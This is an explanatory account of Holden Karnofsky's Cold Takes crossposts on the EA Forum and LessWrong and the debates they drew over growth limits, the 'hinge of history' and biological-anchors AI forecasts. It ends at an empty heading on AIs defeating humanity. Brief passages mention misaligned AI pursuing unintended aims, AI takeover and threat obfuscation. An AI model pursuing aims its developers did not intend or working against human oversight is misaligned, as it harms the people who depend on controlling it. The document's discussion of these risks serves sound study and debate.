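# Cold Takes on the EA Forum and LessWrong: crossposts and comment debates, 2021–2023

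## How Cold Takes essays reached the forums

Holden Karnofsky started the blog Cold Takes in July 2021. He had earlier co-founded GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few of them, and was then co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose causes include AI risk and pandemic preparedness. According to Cold Takes' *About* (2021), he chose the name because he wrote most of his posts at least a month before publishing them and put up only what still seemed worth posting. He has since moved to the AI company Anthropic, where, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, he works on its responsible scaling policy, a commitment to hold back more capable AI unless specified protections are in place.

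Karnofsky described the theme of Cold Takes as "avant-garde effective altruism". Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use their money and careers where these will help others most. Most newcomers start with donations to global health charities, which Karnofsky compared to Louis Armstrong, whom everybody respects. He planned to write about EA's equivalent of the jazz that outsiders hardly recognise as music, such as the next ten thousand years or what would follow if people could copy human minds onto computers.

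Cold Takes had no comment section, and only Karnofsky could use its "like" button, as he noted in Cold Takes' *First Post* (2021). Readers could send him feedback through a private form, but anyone who wanted to argue with him in public had to do it elsewhere, mostly on the EA Forum and LessWrong. The EA Forum serves the effective altruism movement. LessWrong serves the overlapping "rationalist" community, whose members care about reasoning well and have long worried about AI. A smaller site, the Alignment Forum, is for technical research on getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. It shares posts with LessWrong but restricts who can post and comment.

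Karnofsky had posted on LessWrong years before he started Cold Takes. In May 2012 he published a detailed critique there of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It became the site's most upvoted article up to then, according to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*. The institute's staff wrote two replies.

Users on all three sites vote posts and comments up or down, and each one's net score is called its karma. Some users' votes count for more than others'. Readers can comment below each post and reply to one another. A crosspost is a copy of a blog essay on such a site, usually with a link back to the original.

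### The plan of July 2021

On 13 July 2021 Karnofsky posted the first essay of his opening series, *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (Karnofsky, 2021), on the EA Forum, and 17 minutes later he announced the blog there. He expected to write one long piece and a couple of shorter ones each week, at least for the first few months. In *New blog* (Karnofsky, 2021), he said he would crosspost the longer and more EA-relevant pieces to the Forum, and the blog versions would link there for discussion. When a companion piece needed more familiarity with EA than blog readers were likely to have, he would post it only on the Forum.

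Karnofsky wrote many of the essays for people interested in EA topics but with no background in them. Under this plan, the people who could answer him in public were Forum users, many of whom had spent years on these questions. This difference between the intended readers and the commenters matters for interpreting the threads.

Linch, an early commenter on the announcement, asked whether readers should also hold their comments for a month before posting them. Karnofsky answered 16 days later that no unusual norms were needed. Peter Slattery suggested videos, saying that blog posts of this length feel like work to many people. The writer for the YouTube channel Rational Animations replied in August that they would like to adapt Karnofsky's posts, and an animated version of the series followed in July 2022.

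### Copies on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

The announcement did not mention LessWrong. Ruby, a LessWrong moderator, copied the 2021 series "The Most Important Century" there with Karnofsky's permission. The series argues that this century could decide humanity's long-run future, and in a note above Karnofsky's introduction, Ruby wrote that it might be "the most compelling extant write-up" of that case. Ruby also promised a post every fourth day until LessWrong had caught up with the blog.

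In practice, the LessWrong posts appeared about five days apart. The introduction went up on 3 September 2021, *The Duplicator* on 8 September, two pieces on digital people on 13 September, *This Can't Go On* on 18 September and the first part of the AI forecasts on 24 September, according to the list of linking posts under *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*. *This Can't Go On* had been on the EA Forum since 3 August, 46 days before it reached LessWrong. The delay for the opening essay was about seven weeks. Only the introduction appeared on both sites the same day (Karnofsky, 2021, *The Most Important Century*). The two audiences therefore mostly argued about the same text at different times.

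Ruby also "curated" the LessWrong copy of the opening essay. Moderators curate a post to recommend it to the whole site. EA Forum staff also added a copy of *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* on their own initiative, some time after the blog published the essay in November 2022.

The Alignment Forum received some of the more technical writing, most clearly *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* (June 2023). In *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, Karnofsky told a commenter that he had focused the post on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, because readers of that forum tended to focus on it. He also had a long exchange there with the researcher Steve Byrnes about whether it is safer to reward an AI for steps that look reasonable than for results.

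### One thread for the shorter pieces

The July plan left the shorter posts with no public discussion. On 3 November 2021, Karnofsky opened a single EA Forum thread for them, *Comments for shorter Cold Takes pieces* (2021). He would leave one comment for each new piece, and readers could reply beneath it. When formatting trouble kept *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny* off the Forum, he also used the thread to collect comments on that essay until he could post it.

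One of the busier branches, with at least sixteen comments, about a tenth of the thread, belongs to *What counts as death?*, a December 2021 piece on personal identity. Karnofsky holds, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, that in one important sense the person he is now will not exist a moment from now, and that someone very similar will have replaced him. If so, a machine that vaporised him and built an exact copy elsewhere would do him no harm. He thinks people can live with this idea quite comfortably.

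Martin Trouilloud disagreed. He argued that people might be comfortable with the idea of being vaporised and copied on an ordinary day, but only because they were ignoring the vaporisation. Faced with a real machine, he thought, nearly everyone would panic, and rightly, because their own stream of awareness would end for good even if the copy lived on. Karnofsky answered that he saw nothing obviously important in that stream, and that a future person with his personality and memories would lack nothing that "Holden a moment from now" has.

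A commenter with the initials RYC raised a different point about the view, using a passage on Parfit's ethics. According to the passage, if nobody survives the present moment anyway, shooting someone only prevents a new, similar person from existing, which makes a gun a sort of contraceptive. Karnofsky thought the comparison confused failing to create someone with actively preventing them from coming into existence. He also thought that cutting off projects and relationships already under way was a particular kind of tragedy.

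Another reader asked how today's Karnofsky could be blamed for a murder that yesterday's Karnofsky committed, if the two were different people. Karnofsky replied that he was a pragmatist about responsibility, and that society should hold people to account for what their past selves did because doing so gets good results. The reader was not satisfied, since one can decide that a person is to blame and still ask whether to punish them. The exchange stopped there, and neither side seems to have had a decisive argument.

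### The end of the mirroring

Every post Karnofsky made on LessWrong from 29 November 2022 to 28 February 2023 links to cold-takes.com. The last of these is *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* His next six posts, from 13 March to 27 October 2023, do not link to the site.

A missing link is weak evidence on its own, since *This Can't Go On* has none in the listing on the EA Forum's *Holden Karnofsky* page but certainly appeared on the blog. But the follow-up series to "The Most Important Century" supports the same conclusion as the missing links. *Implications of The Most Important Century* lists twelve essays and goes straight from *How major governments can help with the most important century* (24 February 2023) to *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* (18 January 2024), with none of the six in between. The January 2024 post does link to the blog,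 and by then Karnofsky wrote that he no longer prioritised it.

There is more evidence for two of the six. His remark on the Alignment Forum shows that he wrote the *Playbook* with forum readers in mind, and *We're Not Ready*, his October 2023 post on pausing AI and responsible scaling policies, was also written for the forums. The other four are probably forum-only as well: *Success without dignity*, *3 levels of threat obfuscation*, a call for paid case studies, and a discussion with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

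The unlinked posts drew more comments on LessWrong. By April 2025, the six unlinked posts had 158 comments, or about 26 each, while the twelve posts with blog links from November 2022 onwards had 73, or about six each. The intended reader must be part of the reason. An introduction to AI risk gives people who already know the subject little to dispute, whereas the 2023 posts took positions on questions that LessWrong users were arguing about. The subjects also differ, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of leaving the blog.

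### The largest threads

The table gives karma first and then comments. EA Forum figures date from April 2026, and LessWrong figures for 2023 posts date from 6 April 2025. The count of 39 LessWrong comments on *All Possible Views* dates from November 2024. The LessWrong karma of the two 2021 essays and the score of *EA is about maximization* come from undated copies. A dash means there is no figure, though the post may still have had a copy on that site.

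| Post | First posted | EA Forum | LessWrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* | 13 July 2021 | 218 / 48 | 138 / 39 |
| *This Can't Go On* | 3 August 2021 | 130 / 35 | 73 / – |
| *Comments for shorter Cold Takes pieces* | 3 November 2021 | 48 / 167 | – |
| *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny* | 30 November 2021 | 94 / 32 | – |
| *Ideal governance* | 7 April 2022 | 80 / 19 | – |
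| *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* | 2 September 2022 | 533 / – | – |
| *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* | 10 November 2022 | 644 / 79 | – |
| *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* | 23 February 2023 | 420 / 31 | – |
| *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* | 28 February 2023 | – | 80 / 21 |
| *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* | 13 March 2023 | – | 265 / 43 |
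| *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* | 6 June 2023 | – | 90 / 42 |
| *We're Not Ready* | 27 October 2023 | – | 200 / 33 |

Two of these are notices rather than essays. One followed the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had often talked about EA, and the other announced that Karnofsky was temporarily leaving his post to work on AI safety. Both received more karma than any crossposted blog essay in the table, which suggests that users gave much of their karma to news about their own community.

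A post's karma and its number of comments can differ widely. *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, from February 2022, had 298 karma on the EA Forum and only 13 comments. The thread for shorter pieces had 48 karma and 167 comments, though some of those are Karnofsky's own placeholders. Karma is also an imperfect measure of approval. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt worried about users who vote to push a score towards the level they think it deserves. He pointed out that the total is hard to interpret when several people do this in different directions.

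Comment counts can also mislead. At least eight of the 39 comments on LessWrong's copy of *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* are the essay's footnotes or the container for them, because the site displayed footnotes as comments at the time. Roughly ten more belong to a dispute over whether a society without fossil fuels could industrialise, which is only loosely related to the essay's main claim. Counts also don't measure the strength of criticism, since a single comment can weaken an argument more than a long tangential thread.

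Some of the more developed objections are in separate posts rather than in the comment threads. Manheim (2022) answered the essay on maximization in *"Doing Good Best" isn't the EA ideal*, which reached 131 karma. A critique of the "wild" and "wacky" claims in "The Most Important Century" appeared on the EA Forum in April 2023, nearly two years after the series began, and drew 16 comments. The comment counts on the original essays do not include these posts or the discussion under them.

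### How Karnofsky replied

Karnofsky seldom answered comments, and usually answered several at once. When he returned to one set of threads, he wrote in *All of Holden Karnofsky's Comments + Replies* that he had put off responding for months. He found it easier and less distracting from his main work to respond in bulk, though he thought he had waited too long that time. He called his participation "extremely sporadic/sparse" and said that people should consider this when deciding which posts to curate.

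The timestamps support his account. He posted his first three replies to readers of *What counts as death?* on 3 January 2022 at 19:35, 19:36 and 19:37, between four and five days after the comments he was answering, which came from Trouilloud and another reader, calebo. Several of his replies on the Alignment Forum begin with an apology for lateness. The lack of a reply is therefore poor evidence that he had no answer to a comment, or that he had read it at all. When he did reply, he sometimes continued for many rounds, as in his exchange with Byrnes, who kept restating Karnofsky's proposal in his own words until Karnofsky agreed that he had it right.

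## The 2021 debate over whether this century is uniquely important

Karnofsky spread the case for "The Most Important Century" over several months of essays. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. Humanity, or its digital or machine descendants, could one day settle much of the galaxy and stay there for billions of years.
2. Whoever runs that expansion might be able to fix the settlements' values more or less permanently, which Karnofsky calls "value lock-in".
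3. The world economy is growing far faster than it did for most of history, and it cannot keep this up for even another 10,000 years. It will have to stagnate, collapse, or speed up until it hits its limits.
4. Growth could explode if some technology did the work of human minds and people could copy it at will. Digital people (computer simulations of human minds) would be enough, and so would sufficiently advanced AI.
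5. There is a good chance that such AI will arrive this century.
6. This century could therefore settle who or what fills the galaxy, and with which values. If the AI is misaligned, the values could be its own.

The forecasts behind step 5 were disputed separately in 2022. The best-documented arguments of 2021 were about whether anyone should believe they live at such a special time, and whether growth has to end.

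### Three views of the galaxy's future

Karnofsky expected readers to find the conclusion too strange to believe. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, he wrote that its "wildness" was probably the main reason he had doubted it himself for years, but he argued that the alternatives are wild too.

On Karnofsky's radical view, expansion through the galaxy could begin soon after an AI-driven boom this century. On a conservative view, it would begin much later, perhaps in 500 years or even 100,000. But 100,000 years is less than a pixel wide on a chart of the galaxy's whole history, so even on the conservative view, we live at the very start of the short period in which a nearly lifeless galaxy fills up.

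The sceptic thinks expansion will never happen. Space settlement might be impossible, people might not want it, or humanity might die out first. Karnofsky gave these and similar possibilities a combined probability of more than 50%, but he thought it would be strange to call them overwhelmingly likely, since that would take great confidence about the limits of technology or about what people will choose over many thousands of years. He also thought the galaxy looks empty because intelligent life is extremely rare, which already puts humanity in an odd position. Signs of intelligent life elsewhere would have changed his mind a good deal, since whatever had stopped those species from spreading would probably stop humanity too.

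### The hinge-of-history objection

Two days after the essay appeared, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned whether this answered the sceptics. He had in mind an argument by the philosopher William MacAskill about the hinge of history, the period in which human choices most influence the long-run future. MacAskill argued that very few people can live at the hinge but many could wrongly conclude that they do, so someone who reaches that conclusion should suspect a mistake.

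Garfinkel named three probabilities that decide how strong the suspicion should be:

- the chance that someone makes a mistake when thinking about their place in history (call it *m*);
- the chance that someone who has made no mistake believes they live at the hinge (*a*), which depends on how likely it was in the first place that they would live there;
- the chance that someone who has made a mistake believes it (*b*), which measures how far human bias favours the idea.

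By Bayes' rule, the probability that a believer is mistaken is *mb* / (*mb* + (1 − *m*)*a*). Garfinkel gave no values for these variables, so the ones here are invented to illustrate the argument. Suppose one person in ten makes a mistake (*m*), one in a hundred of those people ends up believing in the hinge (*b*), and a careful thinker has a 1 in 100,000 chance of really living at the hinge (*a*). Then about 99% of the believers are wrong.

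Garfinkel could not see how the wildness of other futures would change any of the three numbers. It would be strange if space travel began in 100,000 years, but that is little evidence about how often people misjudge their own importance. He also did not think the alternatives were equally tempting to believe, because "the hinge will come in my lifetime" and "the hinge will come between 100,000 and 200,000 years from now" are psychologically quite different ideas.

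Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied within five hours. In his view, a reader might previously have chosen between "the hinge argument is mistaken" and "we live at the hinge", but Karnofsky had added a third possibility, that we live at a wild time and the hinge argument is still mistaken. He argued that this combination is unattractive because it requires both a flaw in the argument and a wildly improbable position in history. Anyone who already accepts the improbable position needs to accept only a little more to believe that we live at the hinge.

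Christiano argued that a consistent sceptic has to dispute that our time is wild at all. He thought this realistically meant denying that the stars are real or that humanity could spread to them, and that doubts about AI timelines would not help much. He admitted that the reasoning was "philosophically muddled", because he thought most people in the discussion already accepted that most observers like us are wrong to think they can colonise the stars, for instance because they live in a simulation.

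How much is "a little more", though? Garfinkel's next comment gave a way to estimate it. He first separated two kinds of wildness. The world can be wild in its structure, as quantum mechanics is, without this making it any more likely that we live at the hinge. What could matter is wildness in time, meaning that we live at an unusually notable moment. He then reconstructed the argument in two steps:

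1. There are strong reasons to think that the hinge could fall within the next 10,000 years. A reasonable person should give this at least a 20% chance, even though it looked very unlikely at the outset.
2. If it does fall within that period, the chance that it is this century is something like 1 in 100, since 10,000 years contain 100 centuries.

The new starting probability for this century is then at least 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, or 1 in 500. In the invented example above, replacing 1 in 100,000 with 0.002 cuts the share of mistaken believers from 99% to about 36%. The argument depends mostly on the first step. Garfinkel noted that a sceptic can still apply the original objection there, but the evidence for that step seemed to him obviously robust.

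Karnofsky wrote on 29 July that this sounded right, that he also agreed with Christiano, and that he had meant wildness in time. He conceded that the conservative view is in one sense significantly less wild than his own, and that a reasonable person could prefer it for that reason. He only wanted to stop people from placing "an inordinate burden of proof" on moving from that view to his.

This outcome seems fair, and more modest than the essay's title suggests. Ordinary evidence can overcome a probability as low as 1 in 500, but that probability is nowhere near a reason to believe the conclusion, so the evidence has to come from the case about AI.

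### Extinction without machines

On 28 August, a commenter called evelynciara also challenged the title. She described a future that a few people she knew did not find very wild, in which a disaster kills everyone and destroys the electricity and communications systems that advanced AI would need. She took two estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over the next century and a 1 in 10 chance of one caused by AI. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 1 in 15 for everything else, or about one such disaster every 1,500 years. This is probably too high for extinction, since Ord also counts catastrophes that people survive but never recover from. The objection does not depend on the exact figure, however, because species die out all the time and humans are no exception.

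Karnofsky agreed in October that extinction before any meaningful expansion into space would not be particularly wild, but he would still find it wild to think this outcome was certain, or even overwhelmingly likely. His reply slightly changed the essay's claim, from how strange each future would be to how strange it would be to feel sure of one. Garfinkel had noticed this second use of "wild" in July and thought it mostly meant "irrational".

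### The same essay on LessWrong

None of the LessWrong comments works through the probability of living at the hinge of history. In the curation note, Ruby roughly sided with Christiano, writing that it is no crazier to think that this time is important than to think that it isn't. Another user listed the assumptions behind the whole picture, including that other stars and galaxies "are even real", which is the doubt Christiano thought a consistent sceptic would need to raise.

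The best objection in the LessWrong thread is about value lock-in. A message takes about four years to reach the nearest star system and about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so a commenter doubted that one civilisation could stay unified over such distances. Settlers travelling at 0.3 times the speed of light will also outrun those travelling at 0.2, and their descendants will dominate. If the competition rewards speed, it probably won't reward strict loyalty to the founders' values. The galaxy would then fill with many different civilisations, and the result would depend less on what people do now.

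The commenter's main doubt was about a government that achieved total control before anyone left the solar system. Karnofsky had suggested something similar in a footnote about a virtual world whose designers reset it whenever, say, the dominant religion starts to change. If this objection is right, our time could be just as wild but matter much less, so it challenges the series' conclusion more directly than most of the EA Forum thread does.

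### The sum in "This Can't Go On"

The next big argument was about economic growth. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky assumed that the world economy grows by 2% a year, which means that it doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would have doubled about 234 times:

1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

Karnofsky estimated that the galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms. He divided a high estimate of its mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom, which gives about 5.4 × 10^69. Nobody could get beyond the galaxy in 8,200 years without travelling far faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy, which he thought conceivable but very unlikely.

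If he is right, growth can continue at today's rate for at most about 82 more centuries, and this century is one of a small number with unusually fast growth. An economy that doubled every year would reach the same limits within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach them within 20 years.

### Does value need atoms?

The main objection on LessWrong was that economic growth is growth in value, which doesn't require a matching increase in the amount of matter used. Someone who sells a better algorithm adds to the economy without using more atoms, and may even save some by replacing a less efficient one. Another user gave the example of email, which replaced a great deal of paper and is more useful than letters in most ways.

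Several people answered that even software has to be stored and run on something. The objector accepted that value must have some limit, but thought the limit was too far away to matter. The Bekenstein bound is a physics formula for the most information a region of space can hold. By the objector's rough calculation, the galaxy could hold about 2.6 × 10^105 bits, so there are about 2^(2.6 × 10^105) ways to arrange it. If people kept finding better arrangements, value could grow for a very long time.

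But another user pointed out that a large number of possible arrangements does not mean that any of them is worth much. A computer with ten times as much memory can be in vastly more states, but it can run only about ten times as many browser tabs. On the EA Forum, someone calculated that an economy starting from a single bit and growing by 2% a year would fill the galaxy's information capacity in about 12,400 years. If value is proportional to bits, Karnofsky's limit comes only a few thousand years later, but if it is proportional to the number of arrangements, there is no practical limit.

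One LessWrong user tried to avoid the physics and bound value through what people would risk for it. The steps were:

1. Most people would rather face a one-in-a-million chance of death than pay $1,000, so they value their own lives at no more than $10^9.
2. A typical person thinks that the death of all 10^10 people on Earth (rounding up) is at most 10^10 times as bad as their own.
3. Nothing is so good that a typical person would accept a near-certainty of everyone dying for a one-in-a-million chance of getting it. This adds another factor of 10^6.

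Multiplied together, these give a maximum of $10^25 for anything that a person could want.

The objector replied that the $1,000 depends on how rich people are today. If people will pay a fixed share of their wealth to avoid a given risk, the dollar figure rises as they get richer, and the bound disappears. That answer seems right. The person who proposed the bound then restated it in terms of a person's wellbeing rather than money, but was not sure it could be turned into a limit on GDP.

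The same user then raised a problem with GDP itself. If fashion alternated between two goods, and whichever was in fashion cost twice as much and made up nearly all production, each change of fashion could register as a doubling of real GDP, although the economy was only going back and forth. GDP could then grow forever without people gaining anything. The user therefore gave up on ruling out endless GDP growth and suggested restating Karnofsky's argument with a physical measure, such as the entropy that human activity produces each year. The observable universe can hold only a finite amount of entropy, so this growth has to stop.

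### Karnofsky's reply

A commenter on the EA Forum mocked the comparison between dollars and atoms by switching currencies. World GDP was about 10^18 Zimbabwean cents, so if people had access to 10^18 atoms, each atom would produce one cent, and it is hard to say whether that is plausible. The commenter also divided Jeff Bezos's $200 billion by his 78 organs and got about $3 billion per organ, which is an equally poor guide to how much he could earn.

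Karnofsky thought the currency comparison unfair, because the size of today's economy is a real quantity whatever the unit. But he agreed with William Kiely, another commenter, that "several economies per atom" was an intuition pump and not an airtight argument. Kiely had quoted Ord's 2009 remark that some arrangements of matter might even have infinite value. David Manheim replied that he and Anders Sandberg had addressed this possibility in a paper that also argued for more fundamental limits on growth. Their example covered 100,000 years at a growth rate far below 2%.

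On 27 August 2021, Karnofsky published a longer answer on the blog, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He described one way to reach the required numbers, in which a single person has an experience that the market values at $10^85, about 10^71 times what the world produces in a year. Roughly speaking, someone who valued the experience that highly and did not mind risk would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. If one person for every atom in the galaxy took this gamble, they would probably all lose.

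He then tried building up from ordinary happiness. Suppose that the best second of someone's life were worth as much as a year of world output, that every second of a year were that good, and that every atom in the galaxy were a person having such a year. Growth of 2% would get there in about 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years, each of those people would need a year about 20 billion times better still. (Karnofsky's figure for the number of seconds in a year is ten times too high, but correcting it only brings the date forward by a little over a century.)

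He concluded that nobody would reach such a world by growing 2% richer every year. People would first have to learn what makes experiences valuable and how to arrange matter to produce them, after which they would probably get close to the limit quickly. He added that he had never meant to prove 2% growth impossible. The trend is only a couple of hundred years old, and he saw no positive reason to expect it to last another 10,000 years.

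A reader called Zeek questioned Karnofsky's happiness example, in which Karnofsky had said that no single second could be worth more than the year's world economy, because the economy included that second. Zeek argued that seeing a shooting star is not an economic activity, so the best second of a life may not be counted in GDP at all. Karnofsky had told Zeek earlier that even digital goods need some physical space, but there is no answer to this later point in the thread. The objection somewhat weakens Karnofsky's argument, because he had assumed "really real" growth, in which everything valuable about the world's annual output increases by 2%, but had taken the 2% in his original calculation from GDP statistics.

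### What is left without the atoms

If the critics are right that value has no useful physical limit, Karnofsky can no longer claim that today's growth must end within about 82 centuries, or that the only possibilities are stagnation, explosion and collapse. His historical observation that growth has been much faster in the last two centuries than before would still stand. One EA Forum commenter questioned even that, suggesting that earlier societies may have grown just as fast in peaceful times, only to lose the gains to war or plague. Another commenter pointed out that a large share of all the people who ever lived were born after 1650, so it is not very surprising that most discoveries are recent.

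Losing this argument matters less than the length of the thread suggests. Even if the calculation is right, it only places this century among 80 or so fast-growing ones, much as Garfinkel's second step places it among 100. Neither argument singles out this century from the group. The case for singling it out depends on whether AI capable of driving explosive growth arrives before 2100, and that forecast doesn't require a limit on value per atom. The growth essay is better read as a reason not to treat the present as normal.

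One EA Forum commenter objected that Karnofsky had predicted the economy would get much bigger, get much smaller, stay about the same or do something else, and that a list covering every outcome can hardly count as evidence. This is a little unfair, because Karnofsky did exclude thousands more years of steady growth, which many people assume without thinking about it.

### "Wild" and "most important"

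*The "Wild" and "Wacky" Claims of Karnofsky's "Most Important Century"*, from April 2023, and *Why this isn't the "most important century"*, both posted on the EA Forum, criticized the series' vocabulary. The complaint about undefined terms had already come up in July 2021, when peterhartree asked Karnofsky under the first essay what he meant by "wild", since there are many reasons to do a double take at an idea.

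Karnofsky said that much of the essay was about a raw intuition that something is weird, which he was not sure he could fully spell out. He gave two reasons for suspicion. Wishful thinking and ego tend to make people believe their own time is special, and if it really were, one would expect more people to be talking about it. These are reasons to distrust a person who makes the claim, but they do not give a scale for comparing one future with another, and Garfinkel had already said that he did not know how to construct one. Without a scale, "all views are wild" could be true even if one view is ten times wilder than the rest.

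"Most important" can also mean several things. In the essays on space and growth, a century can stand out because events in it determine who fills the galaxy, because its economy grows the fastest, or because it is humanity's last. A century could meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. A century of explosive growth would be remarkable even if nobody alive could influence how it turned out, but people would then have little reason to change their plans.

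A commenter called ofer thought the useful question was whether people should act as if they live at the hinge of history. He imagined Alice, who finds herself elected president of the United States. She reasons that she is far more likely to be deluded than to be president, since the country has many deluded citizens and only one president. The citizens would still want anyone in her position to act as president, because the real president's actions matter far more than those of people who are deluded.

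The analogy in ofer's example works because the deluded citizens do no harm. But people who wrongly believe that they live in the most important century may divert money and careers from problems they were better placed to solve.

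## The 2022 debates over AI forecasts, AI takeover and effective altruism

The argument of "The Most Important Century" depends on the timing of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky based much of his forecast on a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy. Her method, called biological anchors, compares the computation needed to train such an AI with quantities from biology.

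### How biological anchors work

The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the AI would do while running, using the human brain as a guide. Cotra's central figure was about 10^15 operations a second.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train the AI. Cotra used six "anchors" for this. The lowest is the computation a brain does while a child grows up, and the highest is the computation that all animal brains did over the course of evolution. The other four lie in between and rely partly on how much data neural networks need as they get bigger.
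3. Project when somebody could afford that much computation, given cheaper hardware, better algorithms and larger budgets.
4. Weight the anchors by how plausible they are. Cotra also kept back 10% for the possibility that no amount of computation would be enough with the ideas of 2020.

In *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander summarises the report's results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

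Karnofsky's own forecast was a little later. In *AI Timelines*, which he posted on the EA Forum on 7 September 2021, he put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He argued that experts had reached no firm consensus because no established field studies the question, and that expert opinion therefore neither supports nor contradicts his numbers.

### Yudkowsky's critique

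Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expected AI sooner than Cotra did, attacked the method in late 2021. He wrote much of his essay, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works", as a dialogue with a character called OpenPhil. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human abilities across the board.)

Yudkowsky's main objection was that brains, evolution and AI developers use computation so differently that how much one needs can't be inferred from how much another needs. He noted that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers could first draw 20 watts. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had used an estimate of the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI for 2010–2020. Yudkowsky thought Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake with more elaborate numbers,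 since the first AGI might come from a method her estimates don't apply to.

Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra had never assumed AI would come from today's methods. She had estimated when one very expensive method would become affordable. If someone finds a cheaper method first, transformative AI will come earlier, so her date is a "soft upper bound". He had made the same case to other sceptics in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Cotra thought other obstacles, such as a shortage of data, could cause delays, so she treated her median as a central estimate.

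The reply works only if the expensive method would succeed. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, because he suspected that a scaled-up GPT model would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to GPT was a strong contender. He called a slightly modified version of Yudkowsky's assumption "tentative and probably true", whereas Yudkowsky had called the original "tentative" and probably false. This seems to be their real disagreement, though it takes up little of either essay. Language models have since gone far beyond GPT-3, which favours Karnofsky, but developers have also changed how they train them, so this is not a clean test.

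Yudkowsky also cited "Platt's law", a half-joking rule that AI forecasts always put human-level AI 30 years away, as Cotra's median roughly did. Karnofsky replied that his own median was 40 years away, and that several people who had used Cotra's report had medians of 15 years or less. One commenter fitted a line to past forecasts and found that it predicted more than 30 years for a report published when Cotra's was. The law looked better without the forecasts for dates after 2100, and the median forecast was then 25 years away.

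Karnofsky even defended Moravec's 1988 prediction of 2010–2020, arguing that if transformative AI arrives around 2060, the prediction was impressive compared with the usual view that AI was too far off to think about. This is a generous standard, since Moravec would have been wrong by at least 40 years. It does show that Karnofsky wanted the method to give people who ignored AI a reason to stop ignoring it. He agreed that the method gave Yudkowsky no reason to expect AI later, but it had made Karnofsky himself do so by weakening some biological arguments for early dates that he had previously found more convincing.

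### The comments on Karnofsky's reply

The first commenter thought Karnofsky had missed Yudkowsky's point, which was that evolution and human researchers search for intelligence in different ways and may not look in the same places, so the computation one search needs is a poor guide to what the other needs. Simulating all of evolution would give an upper bound, but one too large to be useful. Karnofsky answered that evolution was only a minor part of the report, and that even the evolution anchor implied about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. He didn't think "A and B are very different" ruled out guessing that B would need no more computation than A.

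A commenter called greghb made the better objection that the shortage might be of data. Developers could train GPT-3 on ordinary text because its task was to predict the next word. It was unclear what data would teach an AI to do science, or whether ordinary text already contained enough. Some physics textbooks print the answers to their exercises at the back, so a model that learned physics would predict those pages better. But nobody had a good way to check whether a model was learning physics, and greghb doubted that GPT-3 was.

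Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on AI forecasts, thought that money could solve most of this. A company that spends $10 billion on computation for one model could spend another 10% to pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years to produce data. Greghb replied that paying people works for easy kinds of data, such as translations, but that this is little evidence that it would work for the hard kinds.

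Karnofsky agreed with greghb on most of the details and called this one of the most compelling objections to the method, stronger than the points Yudkowsky had emphasised. He still kept his numbers, writing that several decades is a long time and that developers would turn their efforts to data once computation became plentiful. They could record how scientists work, or have AIs compete with one another, much as competition between people had made the human environment demanding. These are reasonable guesses, but they come from outside the model, so his confidence in its dates did not depend only on the model.

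Another comment addressed Karnofsky's remark that he and Cotra tended to move their forecasts later because early dates seemed to carry a heavier burden of proof. The commenter accepted this for predicting AI but argued that the burden reverses when deciding what to do, because preparing too early does less harm than preparing too late. Karnofsky agreed. Although his published median was 2060, he said that he often acted as though AI were 10 to 15 years away, partly because his work would matter most if it were.

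The argument over who had forecast better continued for years. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a later LessWrong post, asked whether Open Philanthropy had given people with shorter timelines any real power over its funding before ChatGPT. A commenter on the post was not convinced that Cotra's forecast had aged worse than Yudkowsky's. In 2017 Yudkowsky had made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030, and soon after ChatGPT appeared he had guessed that scaling it up would not be enough for AGI.

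### The weak point of full automation

On 28 October 2021, in *Weak point in "most important century": full automation*, Karnofsky described what he then considered the weakest point of his series. He still thought progress would speed up dramatically if AI could do everything that scientific and technological progress requires. But if AI could do only 99% of it, the remaining 1% might hold back the rest. For instance, an AI could propose experiments that only people could run or approve.

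How much this matters depends on how long the remaining work takes. If it takes 1% of the time that research takes today, research could still become up to 100 times faster. If it takes half, because it includes work like clinical trials, AI can at most double the speed.

### Could AIs defeat humanity?

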